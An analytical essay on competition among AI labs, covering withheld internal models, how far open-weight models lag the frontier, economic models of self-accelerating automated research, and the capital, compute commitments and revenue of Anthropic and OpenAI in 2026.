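Labs already use their best models before anyone else can. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote on 5 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available." He said it had raised productivity so much that the team moved some plans forward by six months. Liberty (2026) quotes the remark in *Living One Model Ahead* and notes that three days later OpenAI announced a mathematical result from a "significantly more capable" model. OpenAI already had this newer model when customers got Astra.

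Sottiaux's remark was an informal post about product plans, and it doesn't measure research progress. But it shows that someone in a senior position saw exclusive access as valuable, and that OpenAI gave up that access once the model was ready to sell.

Mills reports, citing more than two dozen sources, that both OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff are debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models, mainly for safety. Withholding the models would also prevent trailing labs from distilling them or using them as researchers.

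Withholding new models has been expensive so far, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects labs to have more reason to withhold models in future. Before a release, a lab has to build safeguards, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners and train the model for uses that don't help AI research, such as making slides. A lab that expects superintelligence to be worth far more than today's sales might decide that this work isn't worth the delay.

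Labs have done less to limit how rivals use the models they do release. Liberty cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, even though Meta trains competing models. OpenAI's median researcher uses about $600 of inference a day at customer prices. A rival whose 1,000 researchers each used that much would spend about $220 million a year, which would be easy to miss in a bill the size of Meta's. Limits on volume would therefore do little at today's level of automation, unless they were strict enough to drive away large customers.

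A lab could instead train its public models to refuse frontier AI research. Patel thinks this might be sensible as part of a broader rule. Dario Amodei had proposed that labs wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the lab to sell the model publicly for at least 90 days before using it this way. Labs could then no longer build each model with a secret predecessor. But followers still couldn't use a public model that refused AI research in the way Whitfill imagines, at least until they found a way around the refusals.

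### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones roughly indicates how quickly algorithms reach rivals through all these channels combined. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and it was 93 days behind. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

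Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index; its earlier estimate was three months. Mozilla estimates 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A few months before Barry's study, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and estimated its lag at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Open models had lagged by six to ten months through most of 2025.

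| Measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index, best open model on 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Long simulated cyberattacks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |

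Followers may also be getting faster at copying major advances. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, a closed lab jumped ahead and open models then caught up, taking about half as long as in the previous era. With only three eras, this could easily be a coincidence, and the result depends on which models and tests the researchers chose for each era.

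Benchmark lags may understate the real gap, mainly because they are measured from the day a closed model goes on sale. If Anthropic had been using Claude Fable 5.1 internally for two months before its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been about four months behind when it came out, rather than two. Nobody outside the labs knows the real gap, and it would grow if labs kept more models to themselves.

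Tests also tend to use short, well-defined tasks. AISI's longer test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI considers the larger lag on such attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests, and says its setup probably underestimated the open models slightly. But research consists of long tasks, so the larger lag may be closer to the one that matters for automated research.

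Scores can also converge as a test gets old, because labs optimize for popular benchmarks until nearly every strong model does well on them. A follower can then match the leader's score without being as useful. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about it in January 2025. But they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

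However, the lag between models may overstate the lag between algorithms. Most of the leading open-weight labs are Chinese and have much less compute than the American frontier labs, so their models would trail somewhat even if their methods were equally good. The lags also leave out followers' closed models, such as Alibaba's best ones, and some of these may be closer to the frontier than any open model.

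## Does a head start in automated research last?

The best open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly three to seven months. The same lag leaves a follower further behind in capability when algorithms improve faster, and the leader may be able to use its better AI to lengthen the lag. Whether a head start grows or fades depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next one, and on how soon rivals can copy each improvement.

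### When does progress speed itself up?

Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard economic model of innovation, in which A is a lab's algorithmic efficiency and Ȧ is the amount it gains per year. A higher A can make the next gain harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first, but it also makes the lab's AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. The model combines both effects in one elasticity, E, the percentage by which Ȧ rises when A rises by 1% while staff and compute stay the same.

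- If E is below 1, efficiency grows more and more slowly.
- If E equals 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate.
- If E is above 1, growth keeps speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Suppose a lab's efficiency rises from 10 to 20, and its yearly gain rises from 10 to 15. The lab is discovering more each year, but its efficiency now grows by 75% a year instead of 100%. The yearly gain would have to reach 20 to keep the growth rate at 100%, and exceed 20 to raise it.

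In this model, full automation therefore leads to runaway progress only if E exceeds 1. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Economists have found E to be well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Historical estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1, unless they count the research that AI itself contributes.

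E can also change over time. AI may be good at improving only some of the algorithms that go into training. Code that uses chips at 50% of their capacity can get at most twice as fast, and once AI has reduced the compute needed for the easy parts, the parts it can't improve use most of the remaining compute. In that case, progress would speed up for a while and then slow down again. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) allows for a similar range of outcomes, ranging from runaway growth through a one-time increase in speed to gains that soon fizzle out.

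### How close is AI research to the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback loop into three parts. Progress accelerates by itself if their product exceeds 1:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return equals 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. To complete the loop, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1%, so a whole point must raise it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

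The hardest part to measure is how much research effort actually rises as models improve. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. If there was no gain at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, productivity grew by about 9% per point, compounded, and the feedback loop had roughly 60% of the strength it needed.

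The fourfold estimate is probably too high. It also describes people's productivity, but research effort depends on compute as well. If labour and compute have equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas function, a fourfold gain in labour doubles research effort, and each point is worth about 4%. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated a speed-up of about 2.8 times from Anthropic's code output, which would lower the value of each point to about 3%. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation.

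Other changes to the assumptions would bring the loop closer to the threshold or past it. The threefold rate of algorithmic progress comes from a study of pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency grows tenfold a year when post-training is included. If that is right and research inputs still triple each year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the observed 9%. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the recent figure may be higher. For example, if productivity had risen only 1.4-fold over the first eight points, it would have risen by about 14% a point over the last eight.

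The comparison of 15% with 9% is therefore weak evidence of which side of the threshold AI research is on. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### What later evidence adds

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled makes a strong feedback loop more likely, but the pace could also double below the threshold. The threshold assumes fixed staff and compute, and labs have been giving far more compute to AI systems that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Such a shift cannot keep raising the pace indefinitely, because the share cannot exceed 100%.

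Cotra estimates that researchers must work about ten times faster to double the pace. In the same calculation, a tenfold speedup over 16 points is about 15% a point, right at the threshold. But Anthropic's models have probably gained more than 16 points by now, and over 20 points the figure would be 12%. Counting labour as half of research effort would roughly halve either figure.

In October 2026, Tadepalli published a calibration that puts the automated research loop slightly above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output AI gets from each unit of compute on those tasks. Acceleration sustains itself only if both have a return above 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), but both intervals extend below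 1. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulated draws, so it is the more likely bottleneck.

An experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that returns diminish quickly as spending on AI agents for research increases. The agents looked for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. When humans do this work, each 1% of extra speed costs roughly $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars in a run. This is one run on one small task, and better models may get further before they stall.

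According to Mowshowitz, METR, by contrast, saw no clear bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes the loop is already above the threshold. The published evidence fits either a loop that is getting stronger but is still somewhat below the threshold or one that has just crossed it.

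### Two labs that copy nothing

Cunningham and colleagues warn that small gaps in technical skill between AI companies could become large gaps in capability and power, but they do not model competing labs. The results here are a derivation from their model, for two labs that learn nothing from each other. Each lab's efficiency grows as follows:

growth rate of A = c × A^(E − 1)

Here c depends on the lab's staff and compute. Suppose both labs have the same c, but the leader started earlier and is now twice as efficient. The follower's efficiency is growing at a rate that, if constant, would triple it in a year. The table shows the leader's efficiency as a multiple of the follower's.

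| Elasticity (E) | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 10.9 |

The leader's proportional lead fades below the threshold, stays constant at the threshold, and grows above it. With an elasticity of 1.2, the leader's efficiency would become infinite in just under four years under the formula, so some limit outside the model would have to slow its growth before then.

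In all three cases, the follower reaches each level of efficiency the same number of months after the leader, about seven to nine in this example. The amount of efficiency the leader gains during that lag shrinks over time if progress slows down and grows if progress speeds up.

An advantage in compute lasts longer. Suppose the labs start with equal efficiency, but the leader has twice the compute, which makes its research twice as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, the leader is 1.8 times as efficient as the follower after one year and 2.6 times after three, and the ratio approaches 4. The leader keeps this advantage for as long as it keeps the extra compute. The follower also falls further behind in time, because it needs two years to get as far as the leader got in one. At the threshold, the leader's efficiency grows ninefold a year and the follower's threefold, so the ratio triples every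 year without limit.

Real labs also add compute every year. If both labs add it at the same pace, they reach the same discoveries sooner, so an old head start fades faster when the loop is below the threshold. If growing compute keeps the follower's efficiency tripling each year, a twofold lead shrinks to 1.4-fold in about 17 months with an elasticity of 0.5, compared with about 26 months if compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.9 and the same growth in efficiency, the lead takes about six and a half years to shrink that much. A lead could therefore last through several generations of models even if the loop never crosses the threshold.

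### Copying after a delay

Suppose instead that the follower gets every one of the leader's methods after a fixed delay. The gap in efficiency is then whatever the leader gains during the delay:

gap = (yearly growth factor)^(delay in years)

If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, a six-month delay leaves a gap of 3^0.5, or about 1.7-fold. If progress goes twice as fast, two years of threefold gains happen in one, so efficiency grows ninefold a year and the same six-month delay leaves a threefold gap.

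| Growth in efficiency per year | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 9× | 1.7 | 3 | 9 |
| 27× | 2.3 | 5.2 | 27 |

The last row may already be relevant. By Cotra's reasoning, if overall progress is twice as fast, algorithms could be improving three times as fast, which would turn threefold growth into 27-fold growth.

The slope that Cunningham and colleagues use implies that a 1.7-fold gap in efficiency equals about 3.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a threefold gap about 7. Both are larger than the two-point lead that OpenAI's best model had over Anthropic's in September 2026, so a six-month delay in copying could matter a great deal among the leading labs.

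However, the delay may not stay fixed. If progress doubles in speed and a follower halves its delay, the gap stays at 1.7-fold. Automation will probably shorten the delay, but not below the time a final training run takes. If that run takes three months and efficiency grows 27-fold a year, the gap cannot fall below 2.3-fold.

Copying limits the leader most when the leader has more compute than the follower, because its lead in months would otherwise keep growing. A follower that copies is never further behind in methods than the delay before it can copy them, although it still has less compute to use them with.

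Copying also means the whole industry can accelerate without any lab pulling away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) examines how a similar threshold depends on links between several research actors. In the simpler two-lab derivation, suppose a 1% gain in a lab's own efficiency raises its discoveries by 0.7%, and a 1% gain in its rival's efficiency raises them by 0.5%. If both labs improve by 1%, each discovers 1.2% more, so progress accelerates. But a lab with a 1% lead discovers only 0.7% − 0.5% = 0.2% more than its rival, far below the 1% needed for the lead to keep growing, so the lead fades. Evidence of self-sustaining acceleration would therefore not by itself show that one lab will win.

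### Could a temporary lead become durable?

In a January 2025 essay on export controls, Dario Amodei argued that if AI systems eventually help to build smarter AI systems, a country with a temporary lead might be able to turn it into a durable advantage. He was writing about the United States and China.

In the two-lab model, his argument depends on whether a lab's gains mainly speed up its own research. If the elasticity is above 1 and little of the leader's progress leaks to the other lab, even a small head start grows. If the elasticity is below 1, the head start fades, and the leader stays ahead only if it has more compute.

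The same assumption determines how much a leader loses by slowing down. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Amodei urged AI companies in September 2026 to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. If a lab pauses alone for six months, the damage to its relative position fades over time below the threshold but grows above it. A lab that expects self-sustaining acceleration therefore has much more reason to insist that its rivals pause too.

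*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the research organization RAND, models the wider economic race between a leading and a following bloc of countries. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption, and hardware. The gaps can widen as better AI directly speeds up AI research, wide use generates data that improves the AI, and income from AI pays for more hardware. They narrow because technology spreads and capital is hard to build up quickly.

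Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 combinations of parameters. In 40% to 60% of the simulations, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's while the gap was still widening. The share depended on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly capital could adjust. According to Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, 96% of these cases involved AI speeding up its own progress, and the leader took a median of about ten years to reach a hundredfold gap that way. The leader reached it through accumulation alone in only 82 of the 4,000 simulations, nearly always by reinvesting income in hardware, with a median of about 14.5 years.

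These percentages depend on the parameter ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Someone who considered strong feedback unlikely could choose narrower ranges and get far fewer runaway leads. The result depends on whether feedback outpaces diffusion, so it shows that a permanent lead is possible across a wide range of assumptions but gives little indication of how likely one is. Sytsma also assumes that advanced AI can fully replace human labour and that the countries can use it reliably.

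The model is also of limited use for understanding companies. Methods probably spread more easily between two labs in San Francisco than between rival blocs, because the labs hire from the same pool of people and sell to many of the same customers. Labs can also rent chips from the same cloud providers. This makes a runaway lead less likely for a company than for a bloc. However, a lab that falls behind can lose its investors and go out of business, while a country cannot simply leave the competition.

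Sytsma also tested ways for the follower to respond to a growing gap, including a policy that slowed the leader's research and restricted its ability to expand. When the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own, this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in more than 90% of the cases driven by accumulation, but in only 12% of those driven by self-improving AI. If the same is true of companies, rivals or regulators would have to respond to an AI-driven lead while it still looked small.

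### Do diminishing returns close the gap?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They argue that a developer with a small, fixed budget will eventually have models almost as good as those of a company that spends exponentially more, so money may not provide a lasting advantage under the current way of training models.

The argument uses a scaling law for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

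loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute, and 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Both developers start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations. Each year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The larger developer also raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year.

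By this formula, the larger developer pulls ahead at first, and the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years the larger developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the smaller one, but the gap has fallen to about 0.09. The gap shrinks because both are approaching the same floor and the larger developer has less left to gain.

Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence for this in real models. On a broad knowledge test, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have quickly narrowed the gap with the best models at any price. But when they compared models by size, as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they considered the data inconclusive.

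The result depends on two assumptions, one of which is that both developers get all the improvements in algorithms. If the smaller developer got the better hardware but none of the better algorithms, the same formula would give a gap of about 0.49 after ten years, more than five times the gap when both get them. Private automated research could therefore undermine the argument, since it might let a leader improve its algorithms much faster than everyone else. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares three authors with the original paper, argues that the gap still closes in the long run as long as some progress reaches everyone. It acknowledges that this could take a long time. A lab can earn a great deal of money or run out of it before then.

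The other assumption is that progress should be judged by prediction error or some other measure with a limit. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, but it may never close on a measure without one. They give chess as an example of the first case. The strongest engines keep improving, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so few people who want to beat a human opponent need a stronger engine.

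A model's accuracy on single steps cannot exceed 100%, but the length of task it can complete has no such limit. Suppose a model must get every step of a task right. A model that makes an error on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. A model that makes an error on 0.1% of steps has the same chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. Their single-step scores of 99% and 99.9% look almost equal, but the second model can complete tasks ten times as long.

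Automated research seems closer to the second case. An AI doing research has to plan experiments, run them and fix what goes wrong over days or weeks, so a small difference in reliability could become a large difference in useful research. Followers may catch up on short, routine tasks for customers while the leader keeps its advantage in research, which is the advantage most likely to grow if the feedback loop is strong.

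Even a tiny lead can be valuable if buyers always choose the best model. Fogelson and colleagues mention a government contract that goes to whichever model scores highest, so the leader wins every time. To stay ahead, the leader must keep spending more than its rivals, and Fogelson and colleagues note that it can do so only if revenue grows quickly enough to pay for the extra compute.

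## Is access to capital an advantage in itself?

In May 2025 the technology analyst Benedict Evans argued that OpenAI and the other leading labs "have no moat or defensibility except access to capital", as quoted by Nolan (2025) in *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital*. He thought AI models had become interchangeable commodities, and that anyone with enough money could build one. His example was DeepSeek, which he said had cost around $1.6 billion.

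If Evans is right, capital keeps small companies out but gives a lab little protection from Google, Meta or anyone else who can raise as much. Capital is an advantage over a rival only if the rival can't raise it on similar terms or can't turn it into chips and power in time.

### Raising the money

Anthropic found it easy to raise money in 2026. Two days before its IPO, it expected to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Investors bought 980 million at $83, and the underwriters used an option to buy another 147 million. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the IPO, plus $26.0 billion from a separate sale of shares to seven chip and cloud companies (Anthropic, 2026). The share price rose 17% on the first day, while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above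 IPO price*, 2026).

A smaller lab could not raise that much on similar terms. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, expected the IPO to value Anthropic at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, Anthropic would give new investors about 6% of the company to raise $117.6 billion. A lab valued at $100 billion before raising the same sum would have to give them 54%.

Anthropic's largest rivals can raise similar amounts of capital. Google, for example, announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). So better financing terms mostly protect Anthropic from companies that were already far behind in compute.

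### Turning money into chips

Anthropic's accounts suggest that money wasn't its tightest constraint in 2026. Mowshowitz calculates that by October it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Yet in the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which its amended IPO filing said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If Josh You is right that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute that quarter, about half of it went on short-term deals.

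Anthropic did not disclose how much extra it paid. If short-term compute cost 50% more than long-term compute, it would have paid about $1.7 billion extra, three times its operating loss for the quarter.

Labs avoid this premium by reserving capacity years ahead, often agreeing to pay for the chips whether or not they use them. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases now total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, including $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The contracts run for one to 20 years, and some of the capacity will not be available until 2028 to 2031.

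A rival that raises money today may not have working chips for a year or more, because it takes time to make the chips, construct the building and connect the power. Suppose a newcomer orders as much compute as the leader uses now and waits 18 months for it. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year, the leader will have eight times that amount when the order arrives. Reserving capacity early may therefore be worth more than raising a larger sum later.

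Reserving compute doesn't completely shut rivals out, because labs also rent compute to one another. Anthropic's deals with SpaceX between May and October 2026 cover up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, according to Forlini.

### Owning and renting

A lab that owns its data centers pays for them up front, but it keeps the chips' remaining value and no landlord can take them back. A lab that rents saves its cash and can leave when the contract ends. Anthropic has mostly rented. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by 30 June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that Anthropic's promise to pay lets other companies finance the buildings.

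Renting compute leaves Anthropic dependent on its competitors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", and could learn things about its business that help them compete with it. Anthropic has built software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, partly to avoid depending on any single supplier.

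Anthropic's new program, Anthropic Direct, moves it closer to ownership. Partners provide the land, power and buildings and run the sites, while Anthropic leases the equipment for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion before interest. In some cases Anthropic will buy the chips itself. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data center's cost, according to Tully, so the program takes far more capital than Anthropic has needed before.

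Long leases also carry some of the risks of ownership. Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion (70%) of the $630 billion of contracts that Tully examined. Some of its power agreements last 20 years, while the chip leases last five, so it may have to replace the chips at the same sites three times or find someone else to use the power.

### Why a larger market may not bring more labs

A growing market normally attracts more companies, but the economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why some markets stay concentrated however large they become. A sunk cost is one that a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. Some sunk costs, such as the cost of a basic salt works, are about the same for every entrant. Others are endogenous, meaning that firms choose how much to spend. The main examples are advertising and research, where a firm can win customers from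 its rivals by spending more.

In a simple version of Sutton's model, customers spend S in total, N identical firms compete, and each earns S/N² before subtracting its sunk cost. Firms enter until these earnings just cover the sunk cost.

- If the sunk cost is fixed at F, then N = √(S/F), so a larger market has more firms.
- If firms choose their quality, and raising it by 1% costs β% more, then (N − 1)²/N = β/2. S does not appear, so the number of firms doesn't depend on the size of the market.

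The table uses β = 4.5 and a fixed sunk cost of $6.25 billion. With these values, both cases have four firms when the market is worth $100 billion.

| Customer spending | Firms, fixed sunk cost | Firms, chosen sunk cost | Each firm's chosen spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 4 | 4 | $6.25 billion |
| $400 billion | 8 | 4 | $25 billion |
| $1,600 billion | 16 | 4 | $100 billion |

When the market quadruples, a slightly better product earns four times as much extra revenue. Each firm therefore spends four times as much on quality, which uses up the profit that would have attracted newcomers. Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries and found roughly this pattern. Industries that sold plain goods such as salt and sugar could be much less concentrated in larger markets, but those that advertised heavily stayed concentrated.

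Automated research seems to fit the theory better than human research does. A lab that wants to triple its research spending can't quickly hire three times as many good researchers, so some of the money raises salaries. If AI does the research, the lab can spend the money on compute instead. OpenAI's shift of research compute to internal coding inference shows how fast this can happen.

The model also implies that cheaper research doesn't let more companies in. If automation halves the cost of reaching every level of quality, there are still four firms, and each spends as much as before to get a better AI model. If automation also makes costs rise less steeply with quality, so that β falls from 4.5 to about 2.7, the number of firms drops to three.

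But the theory assumes that spending more on quality wins customers. If rivals can copy most of a lab's improvements within a few months, the lab gains less from each extra dollar and has less reason to spend it. Sutton's later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), also showed that a research-heavy industry can support many firms if customers need different technologies. His example was flowmeters, which measure the flow of liquids and gases. AI could develop the same way if lawyers, biologists and programmers each wanted a specialized model, but so far the frontier labs sell general-purpose models to all of them. Most revenue still goes to closed models, even though open ones are cheaper, which suggests that customers do pay for quality.

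A lab can recover part of the cost of its chips by renting them to someone else, but not what it has already spent on experiments.

### What the labs earn and spend

OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown quickly, but OpenAI depends much more on outside money.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
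| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Operating costs | $17.5 billion | About $21 billion |

The Anthropic figures come from Anthropic's amended IPO filing and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI has not published accounts. Its approximate costs are the sum of its revenue, from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and its loss, from *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

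Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributes its later loss mainly to short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. Stock-based pay is a cost to shareholders, so the adjusted margin somewhat overstates the company's profitability.

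In 2025, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on reporting by Ed Zitron. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which is also an investor in OpenAI. OpenAI later spent less relative to its revenue, about two dollars for every dollar it earned.

Google and Meta can fund AI with money from advertising and other businesses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $125 billion in cash from its operations in 2024, and Meta reported about $91 billion. Anthropic's IPO and private share sale together raised slightly less than Alphabet's 2024 figure, but Alphabet's operations bring in cash every year. Alphabet can also keep funding DeepMind for a long time without convincing outside investors that AI will be profitable.

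That doesn't make Alphabet or Meta independent of lenders. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank puts the combined exposure of six large technology companies, including these two, at just over $4 trillion. The figure includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, so it is not an estimate of likely losses.

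Money alone has not put every rich company at the frontier. Meta is reportedly a large customer of Anthropic, and SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic that it could have used itself. Both facts are evidence against Evans's claim that anyone with enough capital can build a competitive model, although either company could still catch up.

### From revenue to compute and back

Capital could become a lasting advantage if success paid for more success. A lab would spend its revenue on compute, use the compute to build a better model, and earn more revenue from the model. One turn of this loop is:

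next quarter's revenue = this quarter's revenue × share spent on compute × next quarter's revenue per dollar of compute

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion, or 48% of it, on compute. If more than two thirds of that compute spending went to research and development, as it did over the half-year, Anthropic spent at least $3.7 billion on improving its models. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, about $3.04 for each dollar spent on compute in the second quarter. The loop from revenue to compute and back to revenue is therefore $11.6 billion × 0.48 × 3.04, or about $17 billion.

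The calculation attributes all of the next quarter's revenue to compute, including revenue from a larger sales force or growing demand for AI, so it gives an upper bound on the strength of the loop. Some evidence suggests that better models matter, since new models bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. Mowshowitz also links the company's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when several of its models disappointed users and OpenAI's Astra impressed them, though he adds that demand may also have been seasonally weak.

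The loop may be getting weaker. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was about 0.69 times its compute costs. The ratio reached 2.08 by the second quarter of 2026, but You's estimate of compute spending implies that it fell to about 1.7 in the third quarter. Anthropic also lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters to contract discounts and price cuts on new models. If Anthropic earned only $1.70 next quarter for each dollar it spends on compute this quarter, its revenue would stop growing.

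Even a strong loop between compute spending and revenue does not necessarily widen a company's relative lead. Suppose a rival had revenue of $5.8 billion, half of Anthropic's in the second quarter, and the same rates of spending and return. It would spend $2.8 billion on compute and earn $8.5 billion the next quarter, still half as much as Anthropic. Anthropic's relative lead would grow only if its larger compute budget earned more per dollar, perhaps because customers strongly prefer the best model.

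The rival could also match Anthropic's compute spending by raising another $2.8 billion that quarter. OpenAI's losses show that investors will cover a much larger gap. As long as they do, the loop protects the leader very little. If they stopped, a lab that could pay for its compute from revenue would have a large advantage over one that couldn't.

### When commitments become a weakness

Anthropic's costs are much more certain than its income. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay only for what they use. Customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June 2026, according to Kahn, while Anthropic had committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud compute. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would reduce this mismatch. Anthropic concedes in the prospectus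 that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects growth to slow.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The proceeds of the IPO and the private share sale bring that to about $264 billion before fees, or 30% of its $895.4 billion of commitments. Future revenue would have to cover most of the rest.

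Suppose the payments were spread evenly over ten years, at about $90 billion a year. To bring in two dollars of revenue for each dollar spent on compute, Anthropic would need revenue of $180 billion a year, more than two and a half times its third-quarter rate. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would reach that level in less than nine months. At 10% a quarter, it would take about two and a half years. The real schedule is probably less even, but the example shows how much Anthropic's ability to afford the payments depends on continued growth.

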